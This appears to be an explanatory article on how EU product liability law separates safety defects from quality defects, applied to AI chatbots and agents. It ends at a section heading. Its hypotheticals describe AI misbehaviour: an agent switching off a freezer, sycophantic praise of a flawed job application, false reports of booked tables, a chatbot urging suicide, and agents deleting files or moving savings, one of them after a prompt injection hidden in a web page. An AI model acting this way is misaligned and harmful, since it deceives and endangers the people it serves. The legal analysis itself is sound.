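# Safety defects and quality defects: how the law sorts AI failures

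## What is the difference between a safety defect and a quality defect?

A safety defect makes a product more dangerous to people, property or data than the public is entitled to expect. A quality defect makes a product less useful than promised or normal, but not dangerous. A kettle that takes ten minutes to boil has a quality defect, while a kettle that gives electric shocks has a safety defect. Lawyers in Europe and the United States treat the two separately, and the category largely determines who can claim, from whom and for what, and which public body can intervene. Lawmakers developed the distinction for physical goods and now apply it to software, including artificial intelligence (AI), where the same fault can count as either kind of defect.

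"Quality defect" is a convenient label, but statutes generally use other terms. EU legislation uses "lack of conformity", which means that what a trader supplies doesn't match what the contract and the consumer's reasonable expectations require, including fitness for its normal purpose. American lawyers more often speak of "breach of warranty", where a warranty is a seller's express or implied promise about the goods. In EU product liability law, "defect" refers to a lack of safety, so a safe but very slow kettle is not defective under that law.

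### Two kettles

The buyer of the slow kettle relies on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers consumer sales. The kettle must match its description in the contract. It must also do what kettles normally do and have the qualities a buyer may reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. If the manufacturer claimed on the box that the kettle boils water in three minutes, the shop is usually liable if it takes longer.

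Only the consumer who bought the kettle has this claim against the seller. The seller is liable for any lack of conformity that existed at delivery and appears within two years, and during the first year the buyer does not normally have to prove that the problem was there from the start. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. She can choose between repair and replacement, free of charge, unless her choice is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If neither remedy resolves the problem, she can keep the kettle at a reduced price or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. The reduction is proportionate, so if the slow kettle is worth three quarters of a normal one, she gets a quarter of the price back. National law determines whether she can also claim damages.

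A buyer with one slow kettle has a dispute with the shop, and no inspector will get involved. But the directive amended the EU regulation under which national consumer protection authorities cooperate, and such an authority might take an interest in a trader who sells thousands of kettles on a false promise.

The kettle that gives shocks falls under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive or PLD. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*; the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Any natural person who suffers damage can claim, including the buyer's child or a guest who used the kettle. The main defendant is the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant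 can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The shop is liable only if no such business in the EU can be found and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

Compensation covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the kettle, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data with any professional use, or the price of the kettle. An injured buyer therefore claims from the producer for the injury and from the seller, under sales law, for the kettle itself. *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* (Koch, Borghetti and colleagues) described this division of claims under the 1985 directive, and it has not changed since. A dangerous kettle will normally be non-conforming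 too, but a kettle can be non-conforming without being dangerous.

The injured guest has to prove that the kettle was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Liability is strict, meaning that she does not have to prove the factory was careless. The shop's duty to repair or replace the slow kettle is strict in the same sense. Safety law and sales law differ in who can claim and how much they can claim. A buyer's remedies under sales law centre on the price of a kettle, whereas compensation for an injury can be thousands of times that.

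Public bodies also police dangerous products through market surveillance, which means they check products on the market and can order a fix, a withdrawal or a recall. A withdrawal stops goods that are still in the supply chain, and a recall aims to get goods back from consumers. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's law on general product safety, allows businesses to sell consumers only safe products, meaning those that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, present no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with that use. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU general product safety* explains that many goods, including electrical appliances, have their own safety rules, and the general regulation covers what those rules leave out.

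A product can be recalled for a safety defect before anyone is hurt. CCPC's *SHEIN recalls Travel Electric Kettle sold on SHEIN marketplace* (2026), a notice from Ireland's consumer protection commission, covers 67 kettles with an earth terminal that could work loose and expose the user to a shock. It mentions no injuries, but advises owners to stop using the kettle immediately and throw it away. Another recall that spring shows how close the two kinds of defect can be. *Product Recall* (2026), a British government notice, warned that the handles of some Zwilling kettles could loosen or break off, with a risk of scalding users and bystanders, including small children. In the United States, CPSC's *ZWILLING JA Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* recorded 163 reports of handles loosening or separating, and one reported second-degree burn. For most of those owners, the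 fault was presumably just a nuisance in a kettle that had cost $120 to $200, but it was a matter for safety regulators because a failed handle could spill boiling water on someone.

The law treats financial losses differently depending on their cause. Suppose a woman sells tea from a stall, and the slow kettle costs her €300 because impatient customers leave. This is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. She has to claim it under her contract with the shop, without a consumer's special rights, because she bought the kettle for her trade. If the other kettle puts her in hospital and she loses €300 because the stall is shut, that loss follows from an injury, so the manufacturer owes it under the PLD along with the rest of her compensation. The California Court of Appeal similarly classed loss of use by the kind of damage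 that caused it.

It also matters whether someone supplied a product or performed a service. If a café scalds a customer with tea from its own kettle, it has provided a service. The PLD does not apply to services as such, so the customer's claim against the café will typically depend on negligence, although the kettle's manufacturer may still be strictly liable if the kettle was defective. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) illustrates the distinction with cars. People who drive their own car are using a product, while people who take a taxi are receiving a service from a company that uses one. According to the institute, an association of European lawyers, products are treated more strictly mainly because their supply is separate from their use. The manufacturer takes no part in the use and can typically make sure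 beforehand that the product has no defects. Supply and use are harder to separate when software runs on its provider's own servers.

### Why danger is not left to the contract

The classic American statement of the reasons is *Seely v. White Motor Co*, in which a buyer sued the manufacturer of a truck that was a disappointment for heavy hauling. Traynor (1965) wrote for the Supreme Court of California that judges had developed strict liability for "the distinct problem of physical injuries" and not to undermine the law of warranty. A manufacturer can fairly be held to a standard of safety, but not to the level of performance a customer's business needs, unless it agreed to that level. In a passage that the court in *Anthony v. Kelsey-Hayes Co* later quoted, Traynor added that a manufacturer should not be able to make a buyer carry the risk of injury, but that the buyer can fairly carry "the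 risk that the product will not match his economic expectations". This reasoning underlies the US economic loss rule, which keeps most purely financial complaints about products out of tort law.

The argument for separating the two kinds of defect rests on what people can bargain over. A slow kettle can sell for €15 and a fast one for €60, and a buyer who chooses badly loses little more than the price. But a buyer cannot see a loose earth terminal, and a guest who gets a shock from it took no part in the purchase. EU law follows this reasoning quite closely. Under the sales directive, a shop may sell a substandard kettle if it specifically tells the buyer about the shortcoming and the buyer expressly and separately accepts it. Under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), no contract term can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, and a warning on the box does not make an otherwise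 defective kettle safe.

The European Law Institute argues that if a lack of usefulness counted as a defect, manufacturers would become liable for economic losses that involve no physical damage. Lerch makes the related point in *All Agents Created Equal?* that product liability does not oblige anyone to deliver an optimal product.

The bargaining argument has weaknesses. Consumers rarely negotiate over something like a kettle, and EU legislators evidently did not trust them to protect themselves on quality, since the seller must meet normal expectations even if the contract doesn't mention them. Buyers also still pay for safety to some extent, since under the European Union's safety regulation a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one is available. It is more accurate to say that the law sets minimum standards for both quality and safety, and that the buyer can agree to lower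 only the one for quality.

For some products, the two standards coincide. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire is dangerous because it doesn't work, so courts applying the PLD must take that failure into account.

### Where software strains the division

A kettle has few uses, and a designer can foresee most of them, but the uses of software are harder to foresee. Suppose that a "smart" kettle reports the water temperature to a phone, and the reading is twenty degrees too low. One owner gets bitter green tea, while another trusts the reading and hands a toddler a cup that scalds the child. The European Law Institute gives the example of an app that checks photographs of skin for melanoma and wrongly tells a woman with cancer that she need not worry. The same error rate in an app that names garden flowers would matter to few people, unless someone used the app to choose which wild mushrooms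 to eat.

Counting programming errors does not help much either. Engineers call a program correct when it meets its specification, the description of its intended behaviour. Lerch shows that correctness in this sense differs from legal defectiveness, because an incorrect program may be harmless and a correct one may be unsafe if its specification left out a danger. He also doubts that the public can expect complex software to be correct at all times, even in functions that affect safety. If he is right, a court that finds an error must still decide how much error people have to put up with.

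Updates also complicate the distinction, because they can change a product after it is sold. An update meant to make a smart kettle boil faster, for example, might disable its automatic cut-out. A product can therefore move from one category to the other, perhaps without its owner noticing. Koch and colleagues argued for this reason that a victim should not have to prove whether a flaw was original or arrived with an update. Under the European Union's PLD, the manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from software within its control. If an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies the product, the modified version counts as newly supplied from that moment. The PLD creates no duty to supply updates, but a manufacturer that withholds one needed for safety may have to pay for the harm that follows. Under sales law, by contrast, the seller must make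 sure that the buyer receives the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the goods in conformity.

The hardest problem is probably that software often causes harm through a person's decision. An electric shock injures its victim directly, but the melanoma app hurts its user only because she believes it and stays away from the doctor. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" and notes that EU legislators left causation in these cases to national law, so the same facts may lead to different results in different countries. A 2020 study by the legal scholars Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, which the institute cites, proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software, such as missing an appointment after false reassurance, as part of how the software operates. The long-standing treatment of books and newspapers supports the opposite view, since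 bad advice in print does not make the publication a defective product, even if a reader acts on it and gets hurt.

### Misalignment, sycophancy and deception

AI researchers name failures after the system's behaviour rather than the harm, so their terms don't match the legal categories. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer or user did not intend. For example, a family might ask an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to reduce the electricity bill, and the agent switches off the freezer. The program has not crashed and the bill goes down, but the family did not intend this.

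Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For example, a man shows a chatbot a job application full of mistakes and mentions how proud he is of it. The chatbot calls it outstanding, and he sends it off.

Deception by an AI system is output or conduct that systematically creates false beliefs, for example about what the system has done. An assistant is deceptive if it often fails to get through to restaurants and each time reports that the table is booked. Giving a single wrong opening time is not deception, because the error is not systematic. The term does not presuppose a human-like intention, so it applies whether or not the assistant "meant" to mislead. Developers seldom intend sycophancy or deception, and when they don't, both are also forms of misalignment.

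## When does EU product liability law treat an AI system as unsafe?

A claim under the Product Liability Directive (PLD) fails if the thing that caused the harm was not a product, however dangerous it was. A kettle is clearly a product, but a court may need a good deal of time to decide whether an AI system is one before it can consider whether the system was defective.

The European Law Institute's June 2026 paper on software describes a case that raises most of the difficulties. A lonely person uses a companion chatbot, a program that converses like a friend, for company and advice. The chatbot strongly suggests suicide as a solution to the person's problems, and the person attempts it and is severely injured. Because liability is strict, the company that runs the chatbot cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. But the injured user still has to show that the chatbot was a product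 and that it lacked the safety the public may expect.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Article 4 of the PLD, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines products as movable items and expressly includes software. This settles a disagreement among lawyers under the previous law about whether software was a product, which Januschewsky (2026) describes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses. The drafters deliberately left "software" undefined, according to the institute, but recital 13 gives AI systems as an example. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide courts in interpreting the articles but are not binding by themselves.

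Under recital 13, it doesn't matter whether software is on the user's phone or the provider's servers, so the chatbot company is covered even though its user never downloaded the model. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Software supplied for free is covered too if the supply is commercial. The only type of software exempted is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a small language model online is therefore exempt, but a company that builds that model into its own app is liable for the model's defects.

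Companies that give software away are in a less certain position. Under recital 14, supply counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a firm's website would fall outside the exemption because the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free, but he is not sure. The same doubt presumably applies to a large developer that publishes a free model to attract paying customers to its other services.

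Two further exclusions are harder to apply to AI systems. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, which a chatbot's answers closely resemble. Recital 17 excludes services as such, and a company that answers users' questions from its own servers looks very much like a service provider.

The European Law Institute extends its comparison of private cars and taxis to software, so the answer depends on who is using the software. To identify the user, a court would ask who chose it over other means, who decides when and how often it runs, who enters the prompts or other data, and who first checks the result.

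The lonely person is the companion chatbot's user on all four counts, so the institute classes the chatbot as a product. If a business uses an AI system to serve someone, the business is the user instead. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant recommendation is using the chatbot, but someone who consults a restaurant-rating website is not, even if the website runs a chatbot in the background. Likewise, when a hospital's AI system wrongly clears a tissue sample of cancer, the hospital is the user. The patient's family can bring a strict liability claim against the system's developer, but not against the hospital, because the hospital provided a service.

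These criteria work well for a program that responds to one prompt at a time. They are harder to apply to an AI agent that a customer instructs once to look after her household accounts. She chose the agent, but it then starts its own tasks, gathers its own data and checks its own results, all on the provider's servers. A court could reasonably say that she is using a tool at a distance, or that she has hired a bookkeeping service.

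### Two other routes

If a court did class a digital offering as a service, the institute sees two other ways to bring a claim under the PLD. One relies on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Danish hospital had made a defective perfusion fluid, a liquid for flushing organs, and another hospital run by the same local authority used it in treating a patient. Although the authority was providing a medical service and had never sold the fluid, the court held that the authority had put it into circulation, which opened the way to product liability. Article 4 of the PLD now reflects that result by counting anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

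The European Law Institute applies this to a social media platform whose moderation software shows a user only negative posts until the user becomes depressed and attempts suicide. The platform as a whole may be a service, but if it developed the moderation software itself, it could be liable as the software's manufacturer. It would not be liable as a manufacturer for software it had bought. The institute cites a 2011 French case in which a defective heated mattress injured a patient during surgery. The hospital escaped product liability because another firm had made the mattress.

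The institute is rightly cautious about how far *Veedfald* extends. A laboratory can test a fluid without examining the operation it was used in, but an algorithm that ranks posts is much harder to separate from the feed it produces. The Court of Justice may therefore decide that a claim about the algorithm is really a claim about the service.

The remaining route to liability starts from the app on the user's phone, which is plainly a product. Under Article 4, a digital service counts as a component of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 17 gives as examples live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices. On this view, the remote service behind a chatbot app is a component of the app, and a dangerous component makes the app defective. The institute itself wonders whether this is too far-fetched.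 The navigation system in the recital has functions of its own, which the traffic data improves, but a chatbot app without its service only displays an empty window, so the "component" would be practically the whole product.

### The horseradish cases

The leading case on information concerns a column that an Austrian newspaper printed on 31 December 2016. In it, an expert in herbal medicine recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes instead of hours. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

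In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It regarded the advice as a service and the printed paper as only the medium. Because the advice was unrelated to how the newspaper was presented or used, it was not one of the characteristics by which a court can judge a newspaper's safety. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable, but the reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

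The European Law Institute adapts the horseradish example to a social media platform, where someone mistypes eight minutes as eight hours. If the platform's AI system only displays the post, the platform has the same protection under *Krone* as a newspaper. If the system writes the recipe from various sources and gives the time as eight hours, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. The institute reaches the same result where many users have posted the correct time but the system has wrongly learned to show only the longest treatment. Nobody at the platform wrote the false recipe, but the system's selection of posts caused the injury.

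Under this reasoning, the companion chatbot's provider could not use the *Krone* defence, because the chatbot composed its advice rather than passing on someone else's. The distinction seems sound, since paper and ink are equally safe whatever recipe is printed, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to compose answers. It will be harder to apply to chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that quotes the mistaken post with a link displays another person's error, while one that condenses five posts into a sentence produces something new, and many answers do both. The provider will also argue that the user receives information either way. The institute calls its position on products and services tentative, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

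### How safe does it have to be?

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. Under recital 30, courts must look to the product's safety and "not to its fitness for use", so a kettle is not defective merely because it is slow. A companion chatbot can be defective if it endangers some of its users, even if users love it.

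Courts judge an AI system's safety by what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what the victim expected. A user who believed that a chatbot was infallible cannot hold the company to that belief. An engineer who knew how unreliable such systems are does not lose her claim because of that knowledge, although a court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault herself.

The directive does not specify how much error the public has to tolerate, which is the central question. The European Law Institute stresses that the standard is not absolute safety and that an injury does not prove a defect. But the claimant need not find a mistake in the code or show that a better design was available. Software can be defective because it poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. National courts will have to decide, case by case, whether people can expect a chatbot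 never to encourage suicide, or a skin cancer app never to miss a melanoma.

Lawyers also dispute whether a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer. This could change the outcome of a case. Suppose a skin cancer app misses one melanoma in fifty, while the average family doctor misses one in ten. A judge who weighs risks and benefits would probably find that the app is not defective, but one who asks only what users may expect from something sold as a cancer detector might find that it is, even though doctors miss more melanomas.

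Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists or comes out later. A user injured by last year's chatbot therefore cannot win just by showing that this year's responds to suicidal people much better. But the comparison can still be part of the evidence about what people were entitled to expect, because the rule only prevents it from being the "sole reason" for finding a defect.

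### What counts for AI

Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists some of them, including several that are there because of software. One is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This is about as close as the PLD comes to the idea of misalignment. The chatbot company cannot avoid liability by proving that none of its engineers intended the chatbot to recommend suicide, or even that none foresaw it.

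A court normally judges a product by the safety expectations of the day it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court also considers the expectations at the moment that control ends. Under Article 4, the ability to supply updates is enough to count as control, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the chatbot. If the public comes to expect better protection for suicidal users after launch, the company has to provide it. This may not apply to a model that someone has downloaded and runs offline, because the developer may be unable to change that copy.

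Courts must also consider the needs of the product's intended users. The institute expects this to raise the standard for software aimed at minors. The same argument seems to apply to a company that markets a chatbot as a remedy for loneliness, since it should expect some of its customers to be in distress. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse resulting from a lapse of concentration or from children's predictable behaviour. A company that says its chatbot is for adults only, but knows that thirteen-year-olds use it every evening, will find it difficult to argue that their use was unforeseeable.

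Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires. Courts must also take into account relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and any recall, though under recital 34 a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective. A product that complies with safety rules may still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect more safety than the rules require.

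Cybersecurity is likely to matter a good deal for AI agents. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page deletes its owner's family photographs, a court can treat the agent's vulnerability as the defect. In doing so, it can take into account the other software that people foreseeably connect to the agent. Under Article 13, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner.

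### Why a warning is not enough

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Under recital 31, such a notice alone does not protect the provider from liability, even if it lists every conceivable side effect, just as a warning on the box does not protect the maker of a dangerous kettle. Otherwise, each company could set its own standard of safety by writing a broad enough warning, regardless of what the public expects.

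Labels and instructions are still relevant because Article 7(2) makes them part of the product's presentation, and the European Law Institute considers the role of warnings not entirely resolved. When assessing a warning, it probably helps to consider whether the reader can act on it. Someone told to keep a heater a metre from the curtains can move it, but someone in despair who reads that an AI system's "answers may be inaccurate" cannot tell which answers are dangerous.

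### Testing the exception on a safety filter

Under Article 7(2)(i), fitness for use does count for products whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms. The obvious AI counterpart is a safety filter, a program that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous material.

A filter that parents buy separately to stop their daughter's chatbot from giving her instructions for self-harm is meant solely to prevent injury. If it lets the instructions through and she hurts herself, it has failed like a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire, and its maker cannot dismiss the failure as a mere matter of quality. But one missed message does not automatically make the filter defective, because the failure is only one of several circumstances a court would consider. The court would also look at how the company presented the filter, since "blocks all harmful content" creates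 a higher expectation than "helps to reduce". It would also matter whether the filter misses one dangerous message in ten thousand or every message with a spelling mistake in it.

If the chatbot company built the filter into its own product, the exception in Article 7(2)(i) probably does not apply to the product as a whole, because a chatbot's purpose is conversation. The girl's parents may not need the exception, however. The filter is a component, the chatbot's manufacturer is liable for components within its control, and a court can ask directly whether the public may expect a chatbot to withhold such instructions from a child. If an outside firm supplied the filter and the faulty filter made the chatbot defective, that firm may be liable too, and the parents could claim the full amount from either company.

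Some filter failures are quality defects rather than safety defects. A filter that lets swear words through fails to prevent embarrassment, which is not damage under the PLD, and one that blocks harmless questions about the French Revolution is only irritating. Some users deliberately trick a filter into letting something through and then get hurt. Such tricks are so common that a manufacturer ought to foresee them, but under Article 13 a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault.

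### Proving the defect

A claimant has to prove the same things about an AI system as about any other product. Claimants would often have no realistic chance of doing this against an AI company, which holds nearly all the evidence, so the PLD helps them in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The user of the companion chatbot might present screenshots of the conversation and ask for the company's tests on suicidal users and its record of similar complaints. Under recital 42, the company may even have to create documents by compiling material it already holds, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out a general search through the company's files, and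 judges can act to keep trade secrets confidential. The company can also ask for disclosure if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. Here, it would presumably want evidence of what else was happening in the user's life.

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Under recital 46, this includes a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so a company cannot benefit from having kept no record of what its system did. The company can rebut these presumptions.

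The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The drafters had in mind a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute observes that this presupposes some idea of what the product should never do, which is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a bottle. A recipe assistant that lists bleach as an ingredient has obviously malfunctioned, but only an expert would notice if it recommended slightly too short a cooking time for kidney beans, which are toxic when undercooked.

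Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Whether this presumption helps when the defect led to harm through the victim's own decision depends partly on national law.

The widest presumption is in Article 10(4). If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. This is a real concession to claimants, because national rules on proof often require a high degree of probability.

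However, the presumption may help less than it seems to in chatbot cases, because the user often knows exactly what the chatbot wrote. The parties will instead disagree about whether people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to write it. That is a judgement about the proper standard, and evidence about the inside of the model contributes rather little to it. The presumption should be more valuable where it is unclear what happened, for example when several programs exchanged data and a medical device received the wrong dose somewhere along the way.

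### What the company can say in its defence

Article 11 lists the defences, which the company has to prove. A manufacturer is not liable if it did not put the product on the market, for instance because someone stole an unfinished model and released it. It is also not liable if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence applies only if the law required the feature that caused the harm, so showing that the product met all the rules is not enough.

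Makers of physical goods often rely on the defence that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. This defence is largely unavailable for software and related services within the manufacturer's control, including, under recital 50, machine-learning algorithms. A harmless chatbot that becomes dangerous after learning from its users therefore remains the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer does have a defence if it supplied a safety update that the owner never installed.

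The most important defence for AI developers is likely to be the one for development risks, under which a company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, this depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company itself knew, so a paper on a flaw in companion chatbots would count against a developer that had never read it. The recital also refers to the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. If a flaw was undiscoverable at launch but researchers describe it a year later, a company that still runs the chatbot can hardly use this defence for injuries that happen after that.

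Litigants seem certain to dispute how precisely the defect should be described. A developer might prove that nobody could have predicted the model's exact response to a particular conversation. The claimant would reply that everyone in the field knew that language models sometimes give dangerous advice to people in distress. Recital 32 favours the claimant because it supports liability for unexpected behaviour. If courts accepted the developer's narrow description, the defence would cover almost everything a language model does wrong, since hardly any individual answer is predictable.

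The result may also vary between countries, because Article 18 allows member states to keep existing rules that deny this defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of products where the public interest justifies it. A state could, in principle, remove the defence for companion chatbots but not for other software.

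### Which systems and which countries

The PLD covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The text originally gave the date as 9 December, and some summaries still do, but a correction of 7 May 2026 changed it, as the law firm Reed Smith also reports in *EU Product Liability Directive*. Under the original wording, a product launched on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither directive, because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products from before that date.

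Many of the AI systems that people will use in 2027 were on the market before that date. If such a system injures someone, the old law applies, and it is unclear whether software counts as a product under that law. But an older system can come under the PLD if it is substantially modified, because it then counts as a new product under recitals 39 and 40. Suppose a company launched a plain question-and-answer chatbot in October 2026 and, in February 2027, gives it a personality, a memory and a voice so that it can serve as a companion. The updated chatbot would probably fall under the PLD, but it would stay under the old law if the update only corrected its spelling.

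Whether a modification is substantial will be disputed in borderline cases. Where safety legislation sets no threshold of its own, Article 4 treats a modification as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk. Recital 39 would require only a change in the risk profile, but the article prevails if the two conflict. A developer that predicted in its initial risk assessment that its chatbot would become a companion can therefore argue that the change was not substantial, however hazardous it is. This matters less for products that reached the market after 8 December, because the manufacturer is liable for defective updates within its control anyway. For those products, whether a modification is substantial mainly affects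 the ten-year period after which most claims expire, because a substantial modification restarts that period.

A directive also needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. All member states must adopt theirs by 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*), but some will miss the deadline. In June 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* that many states were making no progress and that the published drafts differed in meaningful ways. These differences are awkward because Article 3 of the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

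Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, passed the government's product liability bill on 8 October 2026, and the act appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. It replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989 and applies from 9 December to apps, cloud services and AI systems. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

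Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October 2026, and the consultation ended on 12 November. As of 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had still not introduced a bill, according to Januschewsky. The draft would apply to products released after 8 December, but until parliament passes it, an Austrian injured by a chatbot has to sue under the country's 1988 act. Once the deadline has passed, Austrian judges must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. They would have to decide how far that wording lets them treat a chatbot as a product.

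## Which losses does EU product liability law leave out?

Article 6 of the PLD limits compensation to injury, property damage and damage to data. A claimant who proves that an AI system was an unsafe product cannot recover any other loss under the directive, even if the same defect caused it. The directive therefore sorts AI failures first by whether the product was dangerous, and then by the kind of harm that followed.

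### A hypothetical: Marta's household agent

Marta, a self-employed translator, pays €240 a year for an AI agent that runs her home and handles her paperwork. She has connected it to her electric hob, her online storage and her investment account. The agent switches on the hob under a pan of oil, and the fire burns Marta's hand and ruins her kitchen. It deletes family photographs and client files that it mistakes for duplicates. It also moves her savings into a fund she would never have chosen, and she loses €12,000. Assume that the agent reached the market after 8 December 2026, and that Marta can prove that it was defective and caused all her losses.

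| Loss | Amount | Owed under the PLD | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns (treatment and lost earnings) | €4,000 | €4,000 | Contract; national law on fault |
| Ruined kitchen | €7,000 | €7,000 | Contract; national law on fault; home insurance |
| Family photographs (cost of recovery) | €600 | €600 | Contract |
| Client files | €3,000 | €0 | Contract; possibly national law on fault |
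| Bad investment | €12,000 | €0 | Mainly contract |
| Wasted subscription | €240 | €0 | Refund under contract or consumer law |
| Total | €26,840 | €11,600 | |

Marta can therefore recover about 43 per cent of her losses under the PLD. If the agent had only made the bad investment, she would recover nothing under it.

### Injury to body and mind

Marta's €4,000 consists of medical bills and the fees she lost while she could not type. Under recital 20 of the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), both are material losses that result from an injury, even though the fees are business income. Whether she also gets money for the pain depends on her country, because Article 6(2) covers non-material losses only as far as national law compensates them. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), the German law professor Gerhard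 Wagner regrets that legislators did not agree on a common rule.

Under recital 21, psychological harm is "medically recognised" only if a doctor has certified it, it affects the victim's general state of health, and it could require treatment. The company owes Marta the cost of therapy if she develops post-traumatic stress disorder after the fire, but nothing for a month of feeling nervous in the kitchen.

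The European Law Institute reads this wording as a clarification and says it may be narrower than some national concepts of damage. The threshold matters a good deal for chatbots and social media. The institute found that American lawsuits against their providers include claims for addiction, anxiety, depression and loss of enjoyment of life. Diagnosed depression would count under the PLD, but anxiety that falls short of an illness would not.

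### The kitchen

Under the 1985 directive, Marta would normally have borne the first €500 of her property damage herself, although some national courts treated that sum as a threshold and awarded the full amount if the damage exceeded it. Legislators have abolished the rule, so the company owes her the whole €7,000.

Article 6 excludes damage to the defective product itself and to a product damaged by one of its own components. Marta connected the agent to the hob herself, so the exclusion does not cover the hob, which is property that the agent destroyed. If the hob's manufacturer had built the agent in or authorised the connection, the agent could count as a component, in which case Marta could not claim for the hob but could still claim for the rest of the kitchen. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not authorise a connection just by making it technically possible.

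According to the institute, if the company argues that Marta used something exclusively for work, it has to prove it. She can claim for a kitchen table where she sometimes translates, or a laptop she uses for work by day and films at night, but not for a printer she uses only for her clients.

### Photographs and client files

The rule for data is stricter, since any professional use rules out compensation. If the fire had destroyed Marta's laptop, the company would owe her for the machine, but not for a folder on it that held both her holiday plans and her clients' contracts. The stricter rule is meant to avoid too many lawsuits (Recital 22). To be compensated for the €3,000 of client files, Marta has to rely on her contract with the provider or on national law. National law is uncertain, because lawyers in some countries, including Germany, disagree about whether tort law protects data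 in the same way as physical property.

The company owes Marta the €600 that a specialist charges to recover her photographs. If she had a backup that cost nothing to use, the company would owe her nothing, because under recital 20 she would have no material loss. It might also owe her nothing if the photographs could not be recovered, because their value to her is sentimental and compensation would again depend on national law. Oddly, she may therefore receive more if she gets the photographs back than if she loses them. Wagner concludes that the protection of private data will have very little practical effect.

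For data losses, the law covers only destruction and corruption. If the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, Marta would need to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which has its own right to compensation.

### Money, privacy and discrimination

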